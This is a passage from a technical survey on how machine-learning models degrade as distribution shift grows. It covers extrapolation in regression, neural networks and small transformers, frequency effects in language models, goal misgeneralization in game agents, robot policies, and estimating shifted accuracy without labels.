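protected model: 1.25 + 0.04t²

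Without any shift, the protected model has a higher loss than least squares, at 1.25 against 1. Suppose its guarantee covers shifts up to t = 2, where its loss is 1.41. At t = 3 its loss is 1.61, against 3.25 for least squares, and at t = 10 it is 5.25 against 26. The protected model's loss rises smoothly through t = 2, but beyond that point another linear model might have a lower worst-case loss.

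Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which this happens. A hidden variable affects both X and Y, so the least squares coefficient for X wrongly includes some of that variable's effect on Y. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but the least squares coefficient is about 1.67. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives about 1.29. The average squared errors in the table are calculated from their equations.

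| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | True causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 2.24 (end of the guarantee) | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5 |
| 10 | 47.67 | 12.18 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift because it leaves out the hidden variable's contribution. Anchor regression has lower error than the causal coefficient up to a shift of about 3.5, and higher error after that.

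The protection also depends on the direction of the shift. In a second example, the hidden variable shifts, and the causal coefficient has a larger error than least squares and anchor regression at every shift strength, although it was the safest choice in the first example. Knowing only that a shift is "large" is therefore not enough to choose among these models.

### Factor values left out of training

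Neural networks can represent far more than straight lines, so in principle they could behave in almost any way outside the training range. Schott and colleagues tested this behaviour on four image datasets: flat shapes, coloured objects in a simple room, generated faces, and photographs of real objects held by a robotic finger. They trained more than 2,000 models to predict the value of every factor in a picture. The models covered 17 approaches, including ordinary supervised networks, networks pretrained on ImageNet, and methods that aim to represent each factor separately within the network.

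The team trained the models on about 30% of the images in each dataset. They chose these images at random in one version of the test and left out certain factor values or combinations of values in the others. They scored each model as 1 minus the ratio of its squared error to the factor's variance, so a perfect model scores 1 and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Scores fell sharply when the test pictures contained unseen values or combinations, most of all on the photographs of real objects. On the room scenes and the faces, scores held up fairly well under interpolation and recombination, but extrapolation still caused large drops. Schott and colleagues suggest that the room scenes are easier because each factor mostly appears in a fixed place in the picture. On some collections, scores fell on new combinations even though every individual value was in the training data. A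 test that only checks whether each value lies in its training range would miss this.

When only one factor was outside the training range, models still predicted most of the other factors about as accurately as before, though less consistently. For example, a model trained without large hearts got their size wrong but still located them.

On the unfamiliar factor, most predictions fell between the training average and the true value. The team measured this by dividing each prediction's distance from the training average by the true value's distance from that average, which gives a ratio between 0 and 1 for such predictions. For example, if training sizes run from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.5, a model that predicts 6 for an object of size 10 has a ratio of 2.5/6.5, or 0.38. On three of the four collections, different architectures made similar errors, with correlations of at least 0.57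 between their predictions.

If a model never answers more than 6, its error is zero at size 6, one at size 7 and four at size 10. The error curve bends at the edge of the training range and then rises steadily.

The models seem to fail at recovering the factors from pixels. When the team gave a small network the true factors in scrambled order instead of the learned representation, the network predicted the factor values with a score of at least 0.99 on the unfamiliar pictures.

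### Straight lines outside the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied simple networks that predict a number and whose ReLU units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Along a straight path away from the origin, every unit eventually stays on or off, and from then on the network's output changes at a constant rate.

Xu and colleagues found that the straight part begins almost at the edge of the training data, although that argument would allow it to begin very far away. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range, and R² was always above 0.99. They also proved a version of this result for two-layer networks trained with squared loss, in an idealized setting where the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. The slope approaches a constant, and the gap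 shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin.

For example, a network trained on y = x² between −1 and 1 might continue in a straight line beyond that range, with the slope the curve has at the edge. It would then predict 3 at x = 2, where the right answer is 4, and 19 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. The error would grow smoothly and without limit as x moved further from the training range.

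For a linear target, the straight continuation can be exactly right. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the idealized network recovers the target everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments the error was much larger when one input had a fixed value throughout training or when some inputs were only ever positive. They connect this to spurious features. If camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing and the network may continue wrongly in those directions. Their condition concerns the directions that the data cover, so more examples from the same directions wouldn't meet it. (Fang and colleagues similarly credited CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training pictures.)

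A network can also extrapolate a nonlinear target if its architecture performs the nonlinear step. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town is the minimum, over neighbouring towns, of the distance to the neighbour plus the length of the connecting road. The addition is linear but taking the minimum is not. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn to add. Xu and colleagues' networks of this kind predicted well on graph sizes and road lengths not seen in training. The designer has to know the right operation in advance, which is seldom possible for photographs.

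### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs move away from the training data, the outputs of neural networks, including image classifiers, often approach the best constant prediction, the one a network would make if it had to ignore the input. They call this the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, it is the proportion of each class in the training data. For a network trained to predict a number with squared loss, it is the average training label.

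The experiments covered eight datasets and three loss functions, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The shifts included CIFAR-10-C, sketches and renditions of ImageNet objects, skin images from other countries, and Amazon reviews by other users. A classifier two-sample test measured the size of each shift, using the classifier's average confidence as the score instead of its AUC. Across the datasets, the network's outputs were closer to the constant when this score was higher.

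The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the rest. To enlarge the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only reviews that the model had misclassified. Models are usually less confident on such reviews, so this selection by itself brings the outputs closer to the constant.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signal inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. The weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the signals from training pictures line up with them. Signals from rotated or noisy pictures line up less well, so they shrink from layer to layer and the biases determine more of the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone gave an output close to the optimal constant.

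This need not conflict with the steadily growing predictions of Xu and colleagues, because the inputs change in different ways. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input doubles the output, and Xu and colleagues study inputs that move outward from zero in this way. Noise or rotation instead changes the pattern while keeping pixel values within their usual limits, and the new pattern matches the weights less well.

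Kang and colleagues found exceptions. Adversarial changes to digits moved the outputs further from the constant, probably because the attack searches for patterns that match the weights. The predictions of a network trained to estimate people's ages drifted towards the constant when faces became blurred, but away from it when scattered noise covered them. The predicted ages rose as the noise increased, perhaps because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

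Drifting towards a constant prediction limits some kinds of loss. With ten equally common classes, accuracy falls to 10% and the usual training loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class, settles at 2.3. A network that was confidently wrong, giving the right class a probability of 0.0001, would have a loss of 9.2.

Developers can also choose the constant prediction that a network moves toward as the shift grows. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing among ten classes earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As the shift grew, this network abstained more often, and its reward fell less than that of an ordinary classifier, whose training gave no incentive to abstain. This didn't require better accuracy on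 unfamiliar pictures.

### In-context regression

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested how the training range affects transformers, the architecture behind language models. In-context learning means that a model uses examples of a task in its prompt to handle a new case, without any change to its weights. The prior-fitted networks for tables mentioned earlier work this way.

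Naim and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on polynomials of degree 1 to 6, drawing inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. Each prompt listed up to 40 inputs with an unknown polynomial's value at each, followed by a new input. The researchers then widened the coefficient range to between −σ and σ and kept the input range the same. The examples still determined the polynomial exactly, and least squares made no error at any σ.

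The table shows results for straight lines (degree 1). Relative error is the squared error divided by the average squared target, so a model that always answers zero has a relative error of 1. The last two rows are for transformers trained on wider ranges of both inputs and coefficients.

| Training range | Measure | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
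| −1 to 1 | Squared error | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| −1 to 1 | Relative error | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| −5 to 5 | Squared error | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | Squared error | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Naim and colleagues call this a cliff-shaped collapse because the first model's error rises more than 4,000-fold between σ = 1 and σ = 2. That rise looks like a cliff on a logarithmic axis, but relative error goes from almost zero to only 2% at σ = 2. It then rises by 13 points in the next step and by ever smaller amounts after that. The curve bends outside the training range, over one or two multiples of that range.

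The comparison with other methods is better evidence of a failure specific to the transformer. At σ = 10, the squared error of kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between inputs, was about 100 times its original value. The targets' average square had grown by the same factor, so the relative error hardly changed. When all the example outputs are multiplied by ten, a regression method's prediction should also be multiplied by ten, and the transformers fell well short of that.

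In a second experiment, the inputs had ten features and a small random network produced the targets. Without a shift, the transformer's relative error was 0.229, much higher than in the first experiment. When Naim and colleagues enlarged only the targets, the error rose gradually to 0.792 at ten times the scale. When they enlarged the range of the features, the error was already 0.768 at three times the range, and at larger ranges it stayed close to the error from always predicting zero.

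The random networks had ReLU units and no biases, so tripling the features also triples the targets. Enlarging the feature range therefore includes the target shift, but it also adds inputs of a size not seen in training, which make the curve steeper.

Naim and colleagues trace part of the failure to final normalization, which rescales the network's last internal signal to a limited size before the output layer. They prove that this keeps every prediction below a fixed limit, so the model can't follow a target that keeps growing. But a transformer trained without this step did no better, with a squared error of 35.98 at σ = 10. They also found that attention, the mechanism that draws on the examples, concentrated on fewer of them as the new input moved out of range. Whether this causes the errors is less clear, because models trained to spread attention more evenly also failed.

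Training on a wider range kept the model accurate at larger σ. The model trained between −5 and 5 had a relative error of about 4% at σ = 10, twice its training range, and the original model had about 2% at twice its own. In these tests, error seems to depend more on the ratio of σ to the training range than on σ itself.

Training on a wider range lowered accuracy on small problems. At σ = 1, the squared error was 0.01 for the model trained between −5 and 5, and 0.13 for the one trained between −10 and 10. A fourth model, trained between −100 and 100, had errors above 2,000 at every σ tested, though all were well inside its range. Its average squared training target was about 11 million, so these errors were small compared with its training targets but very large for lines with coefficients below 10. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with images, where training on strong shifts protected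 against milder ones only some of the time.

These are small transformers on artificial problems, and Naim and colleagues did not test how much larger models would change the numbers.

### What decides the shape of the curve

Different premises produce a loss that rises gradually, rises steeply and then flattens, or grows without limit.

| Setting | Prediction far from the training data | Loss as the shift grows |
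|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a slightly wrong coefficient | Keeps moving with the input at the wrong rate | Squared error grows with the square of the shift |
| ReLU network, curved target | Follows a straight line | Grows without limit as the target curves away |
| Image classifier under noise or blur | Drifts towards the mix of classes in training | Rises, then levels off near guessing |
| Small transformer, growing targets | Stays within fixed limits | Squared error keeps growing, relative error levels off near 1 |

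The third row has a ceiling because the correct answers stay within the set seen in training. A noisy picture of a cat still belongs to one of the same ten classes. In Schott and colleagues' extrapolation test, the correct answers lie outside the training range, so a model that keeps predicting values near the training average makes larger errors as the true size grows.

The fourth row gives one model's squared and relative errors. If its predictions are bounded and the targets keep growing, the squared error must grow roughly with the square of the target, while the relative error approaches that of always predicting zero. Someone who saw only the relative error might conclude that the model had stopped getting worse by three times the feature range.

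None of these premises makes the loss jump at the edge of the training range. The functions involved are continuous, so predictions have no sudden jumps, though they can change quickly where the function is steep. Where the loss starts to rise steeply depends on the features the network uses and how quickly the shift destroys them, not only on the training range. The best ordinary ResNet-50 networks of Li and colleagues had trained on noise no stronger than level 1, yet they averaged 97.4% at level 4 before falling to 84.0% at level 5.

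## Graded shifts in language models, game-playing agents and robots

Naim and colleagues knew the exact training range of their small transformers because they had generated the training data themselves. Large language models are trained on a large part of the text on the Internet, and most developers don't disclose which text they used. Researchers who test these models on larger and larger shifts therefore need a substitute for shift magnitude. They have used how rare a word or task is in public collections of web text, how much a well-known question has been reworded, how long a question is, and how many steps its answer takes.

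All of these can increase as the task itself gets harder. The product 47 × 38 is rarer on the web than 10 × 5, but also harder for anyone to work out. Falling accuracy along such a scale is evidence about distribution shift only if difficulty stayed the same or the researchers could separate its effect.

### A model's own surprise

One could grade the shift using the model's own probabilities, treating low-probability text as unfamiliar. The usual measure is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each word or symbol in the correct text.

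Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that perplexity can miss errors in a wide class of transformers. If such a model can copy arbitrarily long strings of zeros and ones correctly and confidently, it will copy some other strings wrongly at almost the same perplexity. Suppose a model gives probabilities near 1 to the first 999 symbols of a string and 0.0001 to the last. Its log-perplexity is 9.21/1,000, or about 0.009, close to the perfect value of 0, yet the copy is wrong. The team saw this pattern in a small transformer and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew longer, the perplexities of a string of zeros and of the same string ending in a one got closer, while the chance of copying the second string correctly fell sharply.

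A less accurate model can also have better perplexity if it is less overconfident. In a task with two possible answers, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99.9% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.69. A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.61, and lower is better. Veličković and colleagues tracked a language model through training and found that distribution shifts were a key reason why choosing a version by perplexity gave the wrong one.

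### Rare numbers and rare ciphers

A few developers have published their training text, so researchers can count how often each number appears in it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this for GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on an 800-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. They asked the model to multiply or add two numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They then ranked the questions by how often the first number appears in the Pile and subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

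| Task | Average accuracy | Gap, by frequency of the first number | Gap, by how often the first number appears near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |

Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so all these questions are well within the training range by any ordinary definition. Accuracy rose with frequency in the plots for both tasks, and Razeghi and colleagues report no threshold. But the frequent numbers include round ones such as 10 and 50, which are easy to multiply, so some of the gap in accuracy may be due to differences in how hard the questions are.

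In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which vary in familiarity while difficulty stays nearly constant. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, and the same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts. Web text mostly uses three of them: 1, the simplest example; 3, which Julius Caesar used; and 13, a convention on message boards. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least 50% with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% on a shift of 2. A shift of 2 can't be harder than both 1 and 3, so unfamiliarity is the better explanation for the low score.

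Accuracy jumps up and down when plotted against the number of places each letter is shifted. Each cipher's frequency is a more sensible axis, but nearly all the ciphers are either common or rare, so we can't tell from the results whether accuracy drops at a threshold or declines steeply. Frequency also doesn't fully explain accuracy, since GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, which is by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues counted.

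Pig Latin allows a finer comparison. This children's code moves the opening consonants of each word to the end and adds "ay". Its variants differ by a single letter, in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 mentions of four variants in the Pile. GPT-4's accuracy in writing these variants increased gradually with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. Frequency had no significant effect on its accuracy in turning Pig Latin back into English.

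A year later, the group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*). o1 scored about as well on rare versions of five tasks as on common ones, but it was close to 100% on many of them, which left little room for the earlier gap to show. When the group made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", the gap reappeared, and o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

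The probability of the answer also still affected o1's accuracy, which in decoding ciphers was 47% when the correct answer was an improbable string of words and 92% when it was an ordinary sentence. The length of its output was another sign of unfamiliarity. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it generated far more text when using the second letters. Accuracy can therefore stay flat as a shift grows while the model generates more text.

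### Altered arithmetic problems

The GSM8K problems mentioned earlier are school arithmetic questions that were probably in many models' training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers, to make 50 new test sets. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

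In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the main test on 20 of the open models. The starting score comes from only 100 original questions, so for a model with 90% accuracy the 95% confidence interval extends about six points either way. Because the 50 versions of one question aren't independent, the reanalysis allowed each question its own difficulty. It found a significant change for eight of the 20 models, when chance alone would produce about one. Contrary to the original paper's claim, the new questions also contain larger numbers than the originals, and this extra difficulty accounted for some of the remaining effects.

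Mirzadeh and colleagues also varied the length of the questions. One example asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. Longer versions add a further price cut after 25 minutes, and then a 25% discount if the bill exceeds $10. Across four lengths, every model's average accuracy fell as the questions got longer, and overall it fell faster with each added clause. The researchers take this acceleration as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

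A fixed chance of error per step wouldn't produce that acceleration. The three versions of the phone question take about four, seven and nine operations. A model that gets each operation right 95% of the time would solve 81%, 70% and 63% of such questions, so its accuracy would fall less at each stage. The observed steepening suggests that models make more errors per step in longer questions, or that the added clauses are harder than the original ones. Four question lengths are too few to tell which, and raw accuracy also tends to exaggerate acceleration when it is near the top of its range. Długosz and colleagues left the longer questions out of their reanalysis.

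Accuracy fell most when an irrelevant remark was added to the question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then 88, and five of the last batch are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on such questions, and o1-preview's also fell significantly. The test only compared questions with and without the remark, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as the shift grows.

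Later models still lose accuracy to irrelevant material, at least in pictures. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* describes a set of 506 questions whose pictures contain an added detail that is true but irrelevant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 69.2%, and that of GPT-5, released in 2025, fell from 81.6% to 78.1%. Every reasoning model lost more accuracy than the ordinary model it came from. In the newest pair, the reasoning model lost 4.0 points and the ordinary model lost 1.2. The two models in each pair behaved almost alike under ordinary image corruption.

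### A ladder with five levels

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the same 100 arithmetic problems at up to five levels of severity, for 4,473 tests in total. It defines a model's collapse point as the first level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
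|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase or new layout | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |
| Misspellings and noise | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse | Level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | No collapse | No collapse | Level 1 | No collapse |
| Extra background text | No collapse | No collapse | Level 3 | No collapse |
| Conflicting instructions | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |

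A collapse point in this sense is a threshold that any smooth decline will cross if it goes on long enough, so it doesn't imply a breaking point. The table more usefully shows that the two stronger models handled every change that only disguised the problem, and that the weaker ones failed under different changes.

When Golsefid pools all the tests, accuracy declines gently up to level 4 and then drops sharply at level 5, to 65% for o4-mini and between 41% and 46% for the other three models. The drop comes largely from a seventh kind of test, in which the question has no answer and the model should decline to give one. The "levels" of this test are five different reasons why a question can't be answered. At level 5 the question rests on an impossible premise, which the three commercial models identified only 7% to 8% of the time. Pooling put these questions at the end of a scale for rewording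 and noise, so the sharp drop reflects a change of task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 perform.

### Puzzles of growing size

The most disputed claim of a collapse is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased one unit at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to zero beyond a size that depended on the model.

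Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had treated models' trouble writing out long answers as a failure to reason. Some models stopped because a full list of moves would be too long, but did well when asked for a program to generate the list. The test also included a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river. This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test counted the models' answers to those cases as failures.

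The second objection is decisive for the impossible puzzles, but the first explains less. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per move, 15 disks need more than 300,000 tokens, too many for the models of the time. But accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens.

Another explanation is that an answer counts only if every move is right, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of moves. Scores can therefore fall without a limit on length or a sudden failure of reasoning. The table shows the chance of a perfect answer for two hypothetical models whose accuracy per move never changes.

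| Disks | Moves | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.5% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0% |

Both models seem to collapse, although nothing about them changes as the tower grows. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so halving the error rate per move lets a model handle about one more disk. The published curves could also come from an error rate that rises with the number of disks. We can't tell from overall accuracy whether the rate is rising or constant, so it remains unclear whether there is a breaking point.

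Size measures difficulty here, and the Tower of Hanoi is among the most familiar puzzles, so comparing different puzzles better shows the effect of unfamiliarity. Shojaee and colleagues report that one model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but at most about five in the river puzzle. They suggest that the web contains few worked examples of the river puzzle with more than two pairs.

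### Errors over many steps

Agents that play games or control robots also act over long chains of steps, and their actions affect what they see next. Most are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour to earn more reward, or by imitating recorded demonstrations. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step into five parts that can change: the starting state, what the agent observes, how its action is carried out, how the world responds, and the reward.

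They also discuss a formula that compares whole sequences of states s and actions a. Let p be the real behaviour of the world and π the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and let q and π_c be the behaviour of the world and the policy behind the training data. If both start from the same states, the ratio between the probabilities of a sequence under the two is

∏ₜ [q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)] × [π_c(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)]

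The symbol ∏ means that the factors for all the steps are multiplied. If every step makes a sequence 5% more likely in training than in use, the ratio is 1.05 after one step and about 11.5 after 50. If total variation, the measure of shift in the classical bound, is at most 0.01 at every step, success can fall by up to one point in a one-step task and up to 63 points in a 100-step task, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. This is a worst case, since many altered sequences still end in success.

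Mistakes can also lead an agent into states that are missing from its training data, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of error at each of 100 steps. If it recovers after each error, it makes 0.1 errors on average. If one error makes it get every later step wrong, it makes about five on average. The loss differs fiftyfold even though the shift in the environment is equally small in both cases.

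Wibowo and colleagues warn against calling an agent "robust" after testing it under only one kind of change. In their experiments in a simple grid world, and in the published benchmarks they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which part of the step had changed, and no method was best under all changes.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers changed only the coin's position, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently. The end of the level was a spurious feature that had predicted the reward perfectly.

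They then trained new agents with the coin randomly placed in a growing share of the training levels. Agents pursued the wrong goal less often as this share rose, and even small shares made a clear difference. This experiment shows how performance changes with coverage in training. The test stays the same throughout, so it is neither plot A nor plot B. With no random coins, running to the end and seeking the coin earn the same reward, so training doesn't push agents towards either. If the coin is random in 2% of levels and an agent that runs to the end happens to touch it in half of those, the agent succeeds in 99% of training levels, one point below a perfect agent. That gap barely shows in the average training score, but the difference in reward can still push training towards the intended goal.

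### Robots under visual shifts

Robots can make the same mistake. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, study models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In a simulated test, they trained an ordinary model on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then swapped the viewpoints. The model never completed the task it was told to do. Instead, it frequently carried out tasks it had seen from that viewpoint in training, and it scored 0.73 on their measure of shortcut use, which runs from 0 to 1.

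The paper's own method, DILL, trains one network to represent what is happening in a scene and another to represent how the scene looks. The robot model then learns to predict what will be happening a few moments ahead, and to keep information about the scene's appearance out of the signal that controls the arm. With the viewpoints swapped, it succeeded 58% of the time and scored 0.05 on shortcut use.

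They also tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which adds perturbations to a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is the average drop in percentage points across the four visual changes.

| Model | No change | Camera | Light | Background | Sensor noise | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.2 | 61.8 |
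| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 52.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 37.6 |
| Ordinary model with DILL's architecture and varied training data | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 43.8 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 12.5 |

UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT perform better than DILL when nothing changes, and OpenVLA-OFT also does better under new lighting and backgrounds. DILL has a higher average than both because it does better under camera changes and sensor noise.

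DILL appears to have high effective robustness. A straight line through the five other published models that Kim and colleagues tested predicts that a model with 81.6% success on the unchanged tasks would average about 23% under the visual changes. DILL reached 69.1%. Five models make a small baseline, though, and their results differ from the line by up to nine points. Part of the advantage may also be familiarity, because DILL's training included altered viewpoints, appearances and image quality. The ordinary model with the same architecture and varied data reached only 38.2%, so the varied data explain at most part of the gain.

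Each of these figures is an average for one kind of change, so they can't show whether success declines smoothly as the camera moves. UniVLA lost 93.7 points under camera changes, but finding the angle at which it fails would require separate results for each angle.

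## Predicting the drop without labelled test data

A hospital that wants to use a tissue classifier from elsewhere usually has thousands of its own slides but no labels for them, because labelling takes a pathologist's time. It needs to know how many points of accuracy the model will lose there. It could estimate this by labelling a small random sample. If the true accuracy is 80%, the estimate is typically off by about two points with 250 labelled images, three with 100, and ten with only ten. A method that uses no new labels is therefore valuable if its error is two points, because it saves labelling about 250 images, but nearly worthless if its error is ten points, because labelling ten images would do as well.

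### The same inputs with different labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can estimate accuracy on shifted data from unlabelled examples without assumptions about the shift. In an invented example, a model answers "ill" whenever a scan shows a shadow. Half the patients in the training data are ill, and a shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is 80%. Shadows appear in 60% of the training scans but in 84% of the scans at a new hospital. If shadows are as common among the ill and among the healthy as before, the new hospital has more ill patients and accuracy rises to 88%. If instead patients with and without shadows are as likely to be ill as before, accuracy falls to 77%. The unlabelled scans fit both cases, so choosing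 between the two estimates requires an assumption about the shift.

Perhaps shadows are more common at the new hospital, but the chance of illness with or without one is the same as in the training data. In that data, 75% of patients with a shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without one were healthy. Accuracy at the new hospital is then 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%.

The hospital may instead treat sicker people, with illness causing shadows as often as before. A shadow rate of 84% then means that 90% of the patients are ill, and accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%.

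The unlabelled scans are identical in the two cases, so a method that correctly estimates 77% accuracy in one must be wrong in the other. Garg and colleagues prove that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be known only if the assumptions determine how the new inputs relate to their labels. If that relation can change freely, the model's accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

### Agreement between networks

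Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a regularity that a user can partly check without labels. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong. On many shifts, the agreement of pairs of neural networks on the new data is a linear function of their agreement on the old data, on the probit scale. This line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy, which leads to a simple procedure:

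1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled data from the old source, and how often each pair of networks agrees there.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the unlabelled new data.
3. Fit a straight line to the agreement rates on probit axes.
4. Use the equation of that line to convert each network's ID accuracy into a predicted OOD accuracy.

The agreement rates below are made up, and chosen to lie close to the line Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2. A real fit would use many more pairs.

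| Pair | Agreement on old data | Probit value | Agreement on new data | Probit value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.524 | 59.3% | 0.235 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.282 | 83.4% | 0.970 |

The slope is (0.970 − 0.235) / (1.282 − 0.524) = 0.97, and the intercept is 0.235 − 0.97 × 0.524 = −0.27. A network with 80% ID accuracy has a probit value of 0.842, so its predicted probit value under shift is 0.97 × 0.842 − 0.27 = 0.55, or 71% accuracy. The accuracy line that Baek and colleagues fitted with labels has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, which gives 69%. The label-free estimate is two points too high, about the procedure's average error on ImageNet-V2.

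A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others, and it needs at least three networks. The table gives its average error, in points of accuracy, next to the fit of the two lines.

| Shifted data | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 1.1 |
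| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 2.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 1.3 |
| Camera traps | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 | 5.0 |
| Camelyon17 hospital slides | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 5.5 |

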